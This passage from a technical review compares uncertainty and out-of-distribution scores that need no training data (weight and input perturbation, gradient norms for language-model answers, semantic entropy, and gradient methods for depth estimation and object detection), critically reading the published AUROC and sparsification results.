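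The AUROC of weight noise on house numbers falls from 89.31% with the CIFAR-10 network to 50.99% with the CIFAR-100 network, but the AUROC of entropy falls almost as much. The two are within three points of each other on all eight pairs. This doesn't prove that the scores rank images alike, but there is a theoretical reason they might. Small weight noise approximates the Fisher trace, whose last-layer part contains the factor $1-\sum_k p_k^2$. This factor is small when a prediction is confident, so the noise changes confident predictions little. Weight noise is therefore likely to miss the same unfamiliar images that entropy misses, those the network classifies confidently.

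Perturbation also added little to the prediction of mistakes. The four scores had average rAULCs between 0.860 and 0.874, compared with 0.902 for entropy.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) examines the same problem using six mild changes to the image, including rotation, blur and noise. Its score combines how often the predicted class stays the same with how little the confidence changes. On unaltered test data, this score was worse than the maximum probability at identifying mistakes in every model family. For convolutional networks with fixed pre-trained layers and a newly trained final classifier, its AUROC was 5.7 percentage points lower, and it required 8 to 15 times as much computation.

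They explain this with the margin, the gap between the two largest logits. A change to the input can alter the predicted class only if it moves the logit vector by a Euclidean distance of at least the margin divided by √2. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the margin is 3, so the vector must move at least 2.12. A stable class may therefore just reflect a large margin, which can be calculated from the original output. Among images with similar margins, the distance the logits moved predicted mistakes with an AUROC of only 51.5%.

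Perturbations helped when something had distorted the network's confidence. Kalita and Singh's score had an AUROC of 83%, compared with 37% for the maximum probability, at distinguishing normal images from images that an attacker had altered to fool the network. The score also helped with noisy CIFAR-10 images, but not with other kinds of corruption.

### Choosing the noise size

Too much noise can make familiar inputs score higher than unfamiliar ones. The earlier familiar input had probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and the unfamiliar one had (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). If independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reaches each logit, the expected divergence is about 0.0009 nats for the familiar input and 0.0033 for the unfamiliar one, so the unfamiliar input correctly scores higher. If the noise is so strong that the network always returns equal probabilities, the divergences are 0.93 and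 0.01. The familiar input now scores higher because its original prediction was further from equal probabilities.

The right amount of perturbation also differs greatly between networks. Wang and Ji tuned the weight noise between 0.0001 and 0.01, and used 0.008 for three networks but 0.0003 for the CIFAR-100 network. For MC-AA, they used a maximum step of 0.0001 on three networks. This was the smallest value they tried, so a smaller step might have worked better. The unstable results above therefore come from scores with tuned settings, and a user who has to guess the settings could do worse.

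Weight noise has no natural scale. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit, as described earlier, leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the effect of adding the same noise to each weight. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore give different scores. Making the noise proportional to each weight solves this, but the noise is then no longer isotropic. Input noise is easier to interpret. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step of an 8-bit image is about 0.004, so noise of that size is barely visible.

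One option that needs no data is to make the noise small enough that its exact size no longer affects the ranking, but not so small that rounding errors hide the change in the output. The expected divergence then grows with σ², so a user can check the noise size on the test input by halving σ and seeing whether the score falls to about a quarter. This check makes the result reproducible but doesn't guarantee that the score detects unfamiliar inputs.

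Mi and colleagues recommend "tolerable" noise, which barely increases the network's error. Measuring the error requires labels. A user without labels could instead take inputs collected during deployment and increase the noise until a small share of the network's predictions change class. This works only if most of those inputs are familiar.

TULiP, by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TULiP*, adjusts the effect of the noise separately for each input. It adds noise to the weights and measures the average squared change *T* in the logits. It also measures the change *D* when the weights move slightly further along the path from their expected starting values to their trained values. From these it calculates

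$$S = J^2\,(T + \Theta_{XX} - \lambda D)$$

and, if *S* is positive, rescales the changes in the logits so that their average squared size equals *S*. The final score is the entropy of the average prediction, and a high value means unfamiliar. The formula comes from a bound on how much a disturbance during training would have changed the finished network.

Zhang and colleagues report especially good results on near-OOD images and state that TULiP doesn't need the original training data. But *J* and $\Theta_{XX}$ are calibrated constants, and $\Theta_{XX}$ represents an average over the training inputs, so TULiP works without data only if the user can set these constants without a sample.

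### Forward passes or a backward pass

When the noise is small, a gradient can replace the repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average squared change in the logits under weight noise, divided by σ², approaches the sum of the logits' squared gradient norms as σ goes to zero. If the score is the KL divergence instead, the limit is half the Fisher trace. The choice matters because the last layer contributes $C\|h\|_2^2$ to the first quantity, where *C* is the number of classes, regardless of the model's confidence. Small input noise also approximates a squared gradient norm, but with respect to the pixels.

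For a single output, such as one predicted depth, the gradient is much faster to compute. A backward pass takes roughly as long as two forward passes, so computing the exact squared norm takes about as long as three forward passes. An estimate from *M* noisy runs has a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/M}$, which is 45% for 10 runs and 14% for 100.

For a classifier, whether weight noise takes less compute than the exact Fisher trace depends on the number of classes. Like REGrad, the exact trace needs one backward pass per class, equivalent to about 21 forward passes for 10 classes and 2,001 for 1,000 classes. Weight noise with 100 samples needs 101 forward passes in both cases, so it can approximate the trace with less compute on ImageNet. Dropout before the last layer takes even less, because the earlier layers need to run only once.

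Wang and Ji measured a smaller difference in running time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Input noise and MC-AA each took 32.56 seconds, weight noise took 43.16, inserted dropout took 16.15, and REGrad without noisy copies took 29.27. Only the perturbation methods ran in batches, so these times probably understate the speed advantage of gradients when there are few classes.

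## Squared gradient norms in language models

Developers of large language models rarely release the training text, and few users can afford to train several copies of a model to see where they disagree. Data-free methods are therefore well suited to language models. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* applies the squared gradient norm, derived above under an isotropy assumption, to these models' answers.

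### Scoring a whole answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it works as a classifier whose classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary. Backpropagation has to start from a single number, and Grünefeld and colleagues use the average probability of the answer's tokens. For an answer of *T* tokens with probabilities $p_t$, the two scores are

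$$\text{epistemic} = \|\nabla_\theta\, \bar p\,\|^2 \;\;\text{with}\;\; \bar p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(1-p_t)$$

A high value of either score means high uncertainty. The aleatoric score averages the Bernoulli variance, which is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p_t$. For token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.99, the aleatoric score is 0.117. Given a question and its answer, one forward pass over both gives every $p_t$, and one backward pass gives the gradient.

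The product of the token probabilities, though a more obvious choice than their average, shrinks quickly with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the average is 0.9 at any length, but the product falls from 0.81 for two tokens to 0.12 for twenty.

Length still affects the epistemic score, however. Writing $g_t$ for the gradient of $p_t$,

$$\|\nabla_\theta\, \bar p\,\|^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\Big(\sum_t \|g_t\|^2 + \sum_{t\neq s} g_t^\top g_s\Big)$$

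Grünefeld and colleagues consider the second sum an advantage, because it captures how the tokens' probabilities vary together when the weights change. But if the gradients of different tokens are unrelated, the second sum is near zero and the score falls in proportion to 1/*T*. A twenty-token answer then gets a tenth of the score of a two-token answer with gradients of the same size. They don't report how well answer length alone predicts mistakes, which would be useful to know.

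Both scores also treat very unlikely tokens as certain. The Bernoulli variance is 0.09 for a probability of 0.9 and also for a probability of 0.1. The last layer's share of the gradient behaves in the same way. For a single token with probability *p*, it contributes

$$\|h\|_2^2\; p^2\Big(1 - 2p + \sum_k p_k^2\Big) \approx \|h\|_2^2\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where the approximation holds if the remaining probability is spread thinly over many tokens. With a large vocabulary, the most likely token can easily have a probability of 0.1, which means that the model has many plausible continuations. Entropy would be high there, but these two scores are not.

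### The aleatoric score and the unknown scale

The aleatoric score is really an estimate of total uncertainty. Take the earlier pair of equally plausible networks, which give a class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average prediction is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Of this, 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 is epistemic. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(1-p)] = \bar p_\theta(1-\bar p_\theta) - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[p]$$

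where $\bar p_\theta$ is the average prediction over plausible weights. Grünefeld and colleagues assume that the trained network's prediction equals this average. Under that assumption, the network's own $p(1-p)$ equals the first term on the right, the total. Their first-order expansion leaves out the second term, which is the epistemic part. The error is small when the plausible networks nearly agree, and large in the cases where separating the two kinds of uncertainty matters most.

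Subtracting the epistemic part, $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$, would correct this, but σ² is unknown and cancels only when ranking one model's answers. Suppose a one-token answer has a squared gradient norm of 4 and a total (Bernoulli) variance of 0.1. The epistemic variance is 0.004, or 4% of the total, if σ² is 0.001, but 0.08, or 80%, if σ² is 0.02. Because the epistemic part cannot exceed the total, σ² can be at most 0.025, but nothing in the network determines its value below that limit. A user therefore can't tell whether a given answer is uncertain mainly because the model lacks knowledge or because the question is ambiguous.

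Comparing models has the same problem, because each model has its own σ². A squared gradient norm of 40 in one model and 4 in another doesn't mean the first is less certain. Grünefeld and colleagues describe estimating σ² without labelled answers as an open problem.

### Checks against a reference

The earlier comparison with sampled posteriors covered two-class and regression problems. On three problems with more than two classes, the rank correlation between the squared gradient norm and the sampled variance was between 0.91 and 0.97, higher than on two of the three two-class problems. The aleatoric score's rank correlation with its own reference was 0.97 to 0.99 on these problems, but 0.74 on the two-class XOR problem and 0.58 on the two-class rings problem.

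No such reference exists for a language model. The language models that Grünefeld and colleagues tested have at least a billion weights, far more than the largest network in their checks. For these models, they could measure whether the scores predict wrong answers, which is only indirect evidence about epistemic uncertainty.

### Predicting wrong answers

They tested four models on two sets of questions. TriviaQA contains factual questions, such as what Michael Jackson's 1988 autobiography is called. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. They used another language model to check whether each answer meant the same as one of the reference answers.

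The first of three baselines, naive entropy, samples ten further answers and measures how spread out their probabilities are. The second, semantic entropy, does the same after grouping answers that share a meaning. The third, P(True), samples five alternatives, shows them to the model with the original answer, and takes the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether the original is correct. The table gives the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

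| Questions | Model | Naive entropy | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 7B | 57% | 52% | 57% | 61% | 51% | 58% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 53% | 58% | 50% | 69% | 53% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA | OLMo 1B | 47% | 47% | 54% | 51% | 53% | 57% |
| TruthfulQA | Phi-4 | 47% | 58% | 58% | 59% | 63% | 69% |
| TriviaQA | Llama 2 7B | 58% | 56% | 75% | 61% | 60% | 61% |
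| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 53% | 51% | 59% | 64% | 51% | 67% |
| TriviaQA | OLMo 1B | 48% | 58% | 72% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| TriviaQA | Phi-4 | 50% | 55% | 69% | 61% | 42% | 60% |

On TruthfulQA, at least one of the two scores beats every baseline for three of the four models. For the fourth, OLMo, P(True) slightly beats both scores, and only the two scores combined beat P(True). Grünefeld and colleagues claim to beat the baselines for every model, which is true if the combination counts as a score of its own. But the combination comes from a logistic regression trained on answers already marked correct or wrong. Without such labels, a user doesn't know how much weight to give each score, which is the same problem as with the unknown σ².

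They explain the weaker results on TriviaQA by arguing that a model can memorise a distorted fact as firmly as a correct one. Small changes to the weights then barely affect the answer in either case, so the gradient does not show whether the answer is right. On TruthfulQA, the training text probably contains both the popular false answer and the true one, and this conflict could make the prediction more sensitive to the weights.

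The averages support this only in part. The epistemic score falls from 55% on TruthfulQA to 52% on TriviaQA, while the aleatoric score is 60% on both. The combined score is 63% on TruthfulQA and 61% on TriviaQA, so the abstract's claim that it falls to near chance on TriviaQA is wrong. P(True) changes much more, rising from 55% to 69%. The contrast between the two sets of questions therefore reflects how well P(True) works on each more than how well gradients do.

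Adding the epistemic score to the aleatoric one raised the average AUROC by 2.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 5.4. On TriviaQA, the gain was 0.6 points and not statistically significant. So the backward pass seems to help a little on TruthfulQA.

The more useful score depends on the model. On TruthfulQA, the aleatoric score was better for both Llama models, and the epistemic score was better for OLMo and Phi-4. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that models trained on more relevant text have less epistemic uncertainty for the score to detect. This is speculative, especially for OLMo, where the two scores differ by only two points and the standard deviations in these experiments are typically several points. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that the results vary too much for the scores to be reliable on individual answers.

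### Does a large gradient norm indicate a wrong answer?

The AUROCs in the table don't show whether large gradient norms go with wrong answers, as the theory predicts. Grünefeld and colleagues used labelled answers to train a logistic regression on each score. With a single score, the regression can only keep the order of the answers or reverse it, and the labels determined which.

A second experiment, which trained the regression on three models and tested it on the fourth, suggests that the direction differs between models. The epistemic score's average AUROC was 48% on TruthfulQA and 44% on TriviaQA. Dividing the squared gradient norm by the squared length of the weight vector, to allow for differences in scale, did not help.

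Phi-4's epistemic score on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 63% when the regression used Phi-4's own answers and 37% when it used the other models' answers. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if one ranking were the reverse of the other. The same is true in five of the eight combinations of model and question set. Grünefeld and colleagues report that larger gradient norms on Phi-4 went with correct answers. If so, the epistemic score's best result in the experiment contradicts the theory behind the score.

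Phi-4's 42% on TriviaQA is odd in a different way, because the regression used Phi-4's own answers and still had the wrong direction. A few extremely large gradient norms could cause this, since they strongly influence a logistic regression but hardly affect a ranking.

The direction of the aleatoric score may also vary between models. When the regression was fitted on other models, Llama 3.2's combined score fell from 68% to 33% on TruthfulQA and from 67% to 35% on TriviaQA. Its epistemic score was close to chance in every test, so most of this reversal must come from the aleatoric score. Grünefeld and colleagues instead conclude that the aleatoric score carries over between models, based on Phi-4, whose combined score reached 61% on both question sets. They don't report how well either score works when its direction is fixed in advance, as a data-free method requires.

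### Comparison with semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the best-known measure that relies on sampling. It groups sampled answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. *CoE* (2026) gives the formula as

$$SE(x) = -\sum_j p(c_j\mid x)\,\ln p(c_j\mid x)$$

where $p(c_j\mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers in group *j*, after an adjustment for their length. A high value means high uncertainty. If seven of ten equally probable answers name Paris and three name Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.61 nats, however the answers are worded. The gradient and aleatoric scores depend on the exact tokens, so a model that could phrase the same answer in many ways may look uncertain to them.

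Sampling several answers takes a lot of computation, which grows roughly in proportion to their number, as *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The usual procedure, which *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) follows, samples ten answers and uses a second model to check whether they imply one another. Ten answers need up to 90 such checks. If the second model misses that two answers mean the same thing, it puts them in separate groups and the entropy comes out too high. This happens particularly with short answers like those in TriviaQA. The entropy also describes the whole set of sampled answers rather than the one the user receives.

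Computing the gradient norm on an H100, a data-centre GPU, took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per answer, depending on the model. Semantic entropy took 5.2 to 11.3 seconds and P(True) took 3.1 to 7.1 seconds. Grünefeld and colleagues report speed-ups of 46 to 107 times, but these figures exclude the time to generate the original answer. Llama 2 took 10.7 seconds to generate ten sampled answers, so one answer takes about a second. When that time is included, the total for Llama 2 is roughly 1.2 seconds with the gradient norm and 12.4 seconds with semantic entropy, which makes the gradient norm about ten times faster.

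Sampling needs less memory than computing gradients, though Grünefeld and colleagues give no memory figures. A gradient has one entry per weight, so the gradient of a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB at 16-bit precision, in addition to the memory for the weights and the activations that the backward pass needs. Software can reduce the memory for the gradient by adding up the squares for one layer and discarding that layer's gradient before moving to the next.

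All four models in the experiments also had compressed weights, and at least three stored them in 4 bits. Common software passes gradients through compressed weights to other layers but does not compute gradients for the weights themselves. Unless Grünefeld and colleagues worked around this, their gradient norms cover only the small share of weights left uncompressed, which could explain some of the inconsistency between models.

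If all of a model's sampled answers share the same wrong meaning, semantic entropy is zero and the answer looks reliable. *Semantic Energy* (2025) argues from this that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty. The samples all come from one network, so they can't reveal disagreement between models.

Gradient norms have much the same weakness, since a confidently wrong answer will usually get a low epistemic score. When a model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the factor $[p(1-p)]^2$ is about 640 times smaller than at 0.5. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* gives an example where activations may help. A small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, but its internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

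Longer answers cause a further problem for semantic entropy. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) point out in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* that it treats groups of answers as either the same or different, ignoring how similar the answers are within a group and how far apart the groups are. Their method replaces the groups with pairwise similarities between answers, but it still requires sampling.

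### Other methods that avoid sampling

In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) use the direction of the gradient instead of its size. For each layer, they compute the gradient of the loss for a fixed reply such as "Sure" and measure its angle to average gradients from questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer. A small trained classifier turns these angles into a prediction. They ignore the gradient's size because it varies with text length and vocabulary, which is also a reason to doubt the squared norm.

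Both the average gradients and the classifier need labelled answers, so the method is not data-free. It did considerably better than anything in the previous table. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was between 81% and 86% across eleven models, compared with 74% to 81% for semantic entropy and 73% to 79% for the maximum softmax probability. It took 1.5 to 2 times as long as ordinary generation, while semantic entropy took ten times as long.

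Kamat and colleagues state that the last five layers contain over 97% of the useful information. But the first five layers alone kept 96% to 97% of the full method's accuracy, so the information seems to be present throughout the network. Because the reply is fixed, the gradient doesn't depend on the model's actual answer, and the classifier predicts from the question whether the model will get it right. Some of its success may come from recognising difficult kinds of question.

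Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 51% to 58% on TriviaQA in the experiments by Grünefeld and colleagues, over 20 points lower than in those by Kamat and colleagues. The two teams used different models, and Kamat and colleagues balanced the numbers of correct and wrong answers, although balance alone shouldn't change an AUROC. Differences in how they prompted the models or judged the answers may matter more. A gradient norm that beats semantic entropy in one set-up might well do worse than it in another. It also seems worth including the maximum softmax probability in future tests of the squared gradient norm, because it performed well and needs no backward pass.

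*Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* introduces SemGrad, which takes gradients with respect to representations of meaning rather than the weights, on the assumption that a confident model's output distribution should stay stable under small changes to those representations. In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026) track how the activations change as the model generates text. Their method requires neither gradients nor repeated sampling, and they report that it separates correct from wrong answers better than existing methods on several question sets.

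### Wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

Almost all these experiments test whether a score detects wrong answers, which is a different task from detecting unfamiliar inputs. The question about watermelon seeds is familiar, but a model may answer it wrongly because the misconception is common in its training text. *AP-OOD* (2026) uses the example of a recipe given to a model trained to summarise news articles. The recipe is unfamiliar, but the model could still summarise it accurately.

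For a narrow model like the news summariser, researchers can say which inputs are OOD. *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* uses gradient norms for a similar purpose, so that operators can update a search model before searches fail. For a general language model trained on much of the web, hardly anyone outside the developer can tell whether a question resembles the training text, so a fair test is hard to build.

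Grünefeld and colleagues don't test their score on OOD detection because they argue that Bayesian epistemic uncertainty depends on how much predictions differ across plausible weights, not on distance from the training data. A linear classifier, for instance, can be nearly certain about an input far from its boundary, even if that input is very unlike the training data. By this argument, poor OOD detection wouldn't refute their score, but its good result on TruthfulQA is also no reason to rely on the score to flag unfamiliar inputs.

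## Gradient scores for depth estimation and object detection

The gradient scores for classifiers and language models are all computed from predicted probabilities. In monocular depth estimation, a network predicts a distance for every pixel of a single photograph, so it produces no distribution to compare with a target. A user could compute the gradient of each predicted depth, but this would take one backward pass per pixel, or more than 120,000 for an image of 192 × 640 pixels. A practical method needs a single loss that covers the whole image and doesn't require the true depths.

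### A loss from a mirrored image

Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis (2025), in *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*, obtain such a loss by running the network on the image and on its mirror image. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the network on the image to obtain the depth map *d*.
2. Mirror the image left to right, run the network again and mirror the result back. This gives a reference depth map $d^{\text{ref}}$.
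3. Compute the squared difference between the two maps at every pixel.
4. Backpropagate this loss through the decoder, the part of the network that turns internal features into a depth map, and record the gradient with respect to the activations of one layer.
5. At each position, keep the largest gradient across the channels. Enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

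A high value means the depth at that pixel is uncertain. A second version takes the highest value across four layers at each pixel, and a third mirrors the internal features instead of the image. If the depth network also predicts a variance σ for each pixel, the method adds 2σ² to the loss.

Like GAIA, the method uses gradients with respect to activations, so the Bayesian argument about plausible weights doesn't apply to it. The reference depth comes from a separate run and acts as a constant. If the loss is added up over the pixels, the gradient for one activation *a* is

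$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \sum_i 2\,\big(d_i - d_i^{\text{ref}}\big)\,\frac{\partial d_i}{\partial a}$$

where the sum covers the pixels that *a* influences. Each term multiplies the disagreement between the two predictions by the sensitivity of the depth to the activation. Suppose the predictions for a nearby pixel differ by 1 metre and its depth changes by 0.5 metres per unit of *a*. Its term is 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1. For a distant pixel with a disagreement of 0.5 metres and a sensitivity of 4, the term is 4, so the distant pixel looks more uncertain although its two predictions are closer together.

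If the predictions agree exactly, the gradient is zero however wrong they are. The variance scores of Mi and colleagues have the same weakness.

### Results on road scenes and indoor scenes

Hornauer and colleagues tested two networks, the convolutional Monodepth2 and the transformer-based MonoViT. Both were trained on KITTI, a collection of driving scenes with depths up to 80 metres, using either video or pairs of images from two cameras instead of measured depths. Monodepth2 was also trained on measured depths from NYU Depth V2, a collection of indoor scenes with depths up to 10 metres.

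The evaluation tests whether the most uncertain pixels have the largest errors by removing pixels from an image, starting with the most uncertain, and tracking the error of the rest. The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) is the area between this error curve and the curve for a perfect ordering, so lower is better. The area under the random gain (AURG) measures how far the error curve falls below the curve for random removal, so higher is better and zero is no better than chance.

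The AUSE and AURG add up to the largest possible gain, so dividing the AURG by their sum gives the share of that gain a score achieves. Suppose four pixels have errors of 4, 2, 1 and 1 metres, and a score removes the 2-metre error first and the 4-metre error second. The average error of the remaining pixels is 2, 2, 1 and 1 metres after zero, one, two and three removals, compared with 2, 1.33, 1 and 1 for a perfect ordering and 2 throughout for a random one. The AUSE is 0.17, the AURG is 0.5 and the share is 75%.

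The table gives this share, calculated from the published root mean squared error (RMSE) values. The mirror difference is the disagreement between the two depth maps and uses no gradient.

| Network and training data | Mirror difference | Dropout inserted after training | Ensemble of eight networks | Gradient, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, KITTI video | 13% | 75% | −23% | 84% |
| Monodepth2, KITTI image pairs | 22% | −5% | 29% | 85% |
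| MonoViT, KITTI video | 9% | 44% | −31% | 78% |
| MonoViT, KITTI image pairs | 17% | −60% | −9% | 78% |
| Monodepth2, NYU | 26% | 42% | 49% | 32% |

The gradient score does far better than the other scores on KITTI, but worse than inserted dropout and the ensemble on NYU. Its advantage on KITTI also depends on the error measure. When errors are measured relative to the true depth, its share falls to between 44% and 61%, compared with 16% to 34% for the mirror difference. Under this measure, inserted dropout almost matches the gradient score for Monodepth2 trained on video, with 47% compared with 50%.

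Distance may explain part of the difference between the two measures. An error of 5% is 0.25 metres at a distance of 5 metres but 3 metres at 60 metres, so the RMSE depends heavily on distant pixels. Any score that tends to rise with distance will do well on the RMSE measure. The predicted depth is such a score and requires no extra computation, but Hornauer and colleagues do not report how well it would do.

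The choice of reference made little difference on KITTI. For Monodepth2 trained on video, ten different references gave an AUSE between 0.50 and 0.74 metres, including greyscale, noisy and rotated copies and versions that an image generator had made rainy. Using the variance between the depth maps for several such copies, without gradients, gave an AUSE of 3.58 metres. The sensitivity of the depth to the features therefore probably contributes more here than the disagreement between depth maps.

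The reference mattered more on NYU, where the gradient's share of the possible gain in RMSE rose from 32% to 71% when Hornauer and colleagues used the true depth as the reference. This suggests that the mirrored image is a poor substitute for the true depth. But when the true depth is available, the squared difference alone would rank the pixels perfectly, so turning it into a gradient loses information. Multiplying by the sensitivity seems to help only when the reference is weak.

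Hornauer and colleagues also introduce the normalised uncertainty calibration error (nUCE), which rescales both errors and uncertainties to run from 0 to 1, then compares their averages within bins. The gradient score does very well on it, with values of 0.003 to 0.006 on KITTI. However, a few huge errors can push nearly all the rescaled errors close to zero. An uncertainty score that is also close to zero for most pixels will then get a low nUCE even if it ranks the pixels badly. On MonoViT trained on video, the BayesCap method had the same nUCE as the gradient score, 0.004, although it ordered the pixels worse than chance.

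The method is data-free if the user adopts its settings, mainly the layer and the reference, in advance. The choice of layer made little difference on Monodepth2. The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass. For Monodepth2 on KITTI, this took 18.8 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.9 for prediction alone and 53.0 for inserted dropout.

### A detector's own prediction as the target

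An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class and a score that estimates the probability that the box contains an object. Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, start from the detector's training loss. Since the correct boxes are unknown for a new image, they use the detector's own prediction as the target.

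This works directly for the class. If the detector gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.8, the target is 1 and the gradient is not zero. It fails for the box's position because the prediction equals its own target, so the difference and its gradient are zero. A depth estimator has the same problem, but there the mirrored image solves it by providing a second prediction.

Detectors already produce several predictions for most objects, because they first generate many overlapping boxes and then discard all but the best one for each. Riedlinger and colleagues compare the final box with the overlapping boxes of the same class, which they call its candidates. If the left edge of the final box is at pixel 100 and two other candidates have it at 98 and 106, the squared differences are 4 and 36. This part of the loss is zero if all the candidates coincide.

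The comparison has to leave out the boxes for other objects. Otherwise, when one pedestrian is the only target, every correctly detected car would count as a mistake, and the gradient would mostly reflect the cars.

Riedlinger and colleagues also prove that gradients are larger on average for wrong predictions than for correct ones if and only if gradient size and the probability of error have a positive covariance. This result nearly restates what the method requires, so the support for the method comes from experiments.

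### A second model trained on labelled boxes

Riedlinger and colleagues train a second model on summaries of the gradient instead of using the gradient's size directly as a score. They compute gradients for the weights of the last two layers, separately for each part of the loss, and summarise each gradient by six numbers: its minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, L1 norm and L2 norm. For YOLOv3, a widely used detector, this gives 36 numbers per box. The second model, which combines many small decision trees, learns from labelled boxes to tell correct detections from false ones using these numbers.

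The method is post-hoc, but it needs data to train the second model. The training and test images came from the same collection, with ten-fold cross-validation. Even a smaller version that uses only L2 norms needs a trained model to combine them. As with Lee and AlRegib's detector, the results therefore don't show how well a raw gradient norm would do or whether high values would reliably indicate uncertainty.

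The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing correct YOLOv3 boxes from false ones on three labelled photo datasets. MetaDetect summarises the overlapping boxes without using gradients, and its features also serve as input to a trained model.

| Features | Pascal VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's score | 90.7% | 83.0% | 96.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 30 passes | 96.7% | 89.0% | 97.6% |
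| Ensemble of five detectors | 96.9% | 89.0% | 98.0% |
| MetaDetect | 95.8% | 87.2% | 98.2% |
| Gradients, L2 norms only | 94.8% | 86.1% | 97.3% |
| Gradients, all six summaries | 95.8% | 88.1% | 98.0% |
| Dropout, ensemble and MetaDetect | 97.7% | 91.1% | 98.6% |
| The same three with gradients | 98.0% | 91.7% | 98.7% |

The gradients do much better than the detector's own score on VOC and COCO, and about as well as MetaDetect. Adding them to the other three methods raises the AUROC by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, but such differences can matter in practice. On KITTI, when the threshold was set so that the detector missed about 100 of 1,152 pedestrians, adding the gradients removed about 100 false alarms.

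Gradients helped more with the position of the boxes. Riedlinger and colleagues trained another model to predict how closely each box overlaps the true one. On VOC, predictions from the detector's score explained 48% of the variance in this overlap, those from the class probabilities 54% and those from the gradients 63%. This is plausible because the gradients are computed from a loss that includes the box's position, which the class probabilities don't describe.

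The benefit was smaller with a better detector. For Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate of the four tested, the score alone had an AUROC of 94.1% on COCO, compared with 94.0% for gradients. Combining gradients with MetaDetect gave 94.8%.

Gradients of the last layer were also fast to compute. YOLOv3 processed 43 images per second on its own, 35 with these gradients, 31 with Monte Carlo dropout and 9 with the ensemble.

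### What the loss determines

A gradient's meaning depends on what its loss compares, as with the different targets for classifiers. The depth method compares two predictions for the same scene, and the detector method compares overlapping boxes for the same object, so neither gradient is a general measure of how unfamiliar an input is.

The best loss can also differ between datasets for the same task. Hornauer and colleagues compared three losses on versions of Monodepth2 that also predict a variance. The table gives the AUSE for the RMSE in metres, and lower values are better.

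| Loss | KITTI video | NYU |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror difference only | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Predicted variance only | 2.40 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The mirror difference alone was best on KITTI, and the predicted variance alone was best on NYU. Hornauer and colleagues recommend combining the two because the combination was never the worst, which makes it a sensible default for a user who can't measure the errors.

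A loss that suits one purpose may also be unsuitable for another. The class part of the detector's loss resembles the version of GradNorm that uses the predicted class as its target. Huang and colleagues found that this version was much worse than standard GradNorm at detecting OOD images on ImageNet, so success at finding the detector's false boxes is little evidence that the score can detect unfamiliar objects.

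### Mistakes on familiar images and unfamiliar images

Both sets of experiments measure prediction errors on familiar data. *Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Hornauer and Belagiannis, 2022), the earlier version of the depth study, states that its evaluation uses in-distribution images, and the later study follows the same procedure. Many of the errors come from reflections, shadows and hidden surfaces, and more training data might not fix them.

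The depth method's last step rescales each uncertainty map to run from 0 to 1, which also makes the method unsuitable for flagging whole images. The most uncertain pixel gets a 1 even in a familiar scene. The evaluation doesn't penalise this because it ranks pixels within one image at a time. To compare images, a user would have to leave out the rescaling, and Hornauer and colleagues do not test that version.

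In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis (2023) tested the mirror difference on unfamiliar images, using its average over all pixels as the score. They compared it with a new method that trains a second decoder to reconstruct the image from the depth network's features. A large reconstruction error marks the image as unfamiliar, but training the decoder requires the original training images. The table gives the AUROC.

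| Network and training data | Unfamiliar images | Mirror difference | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, KITTI | Indoor scenes | 97.4% | 99.4% |
| Monodepth2, KITTI | Roads in India | 59.6% | 89.3% |
| Monodepth2, KITTI | Computer-generated roads | 76.0% | 99.4% |
| MonoViT, KITTI | Indoor scenes | 94.2% | 99.7% |
| MonoViT, KITTI | Roads in India | 46.5% | 96.0% |
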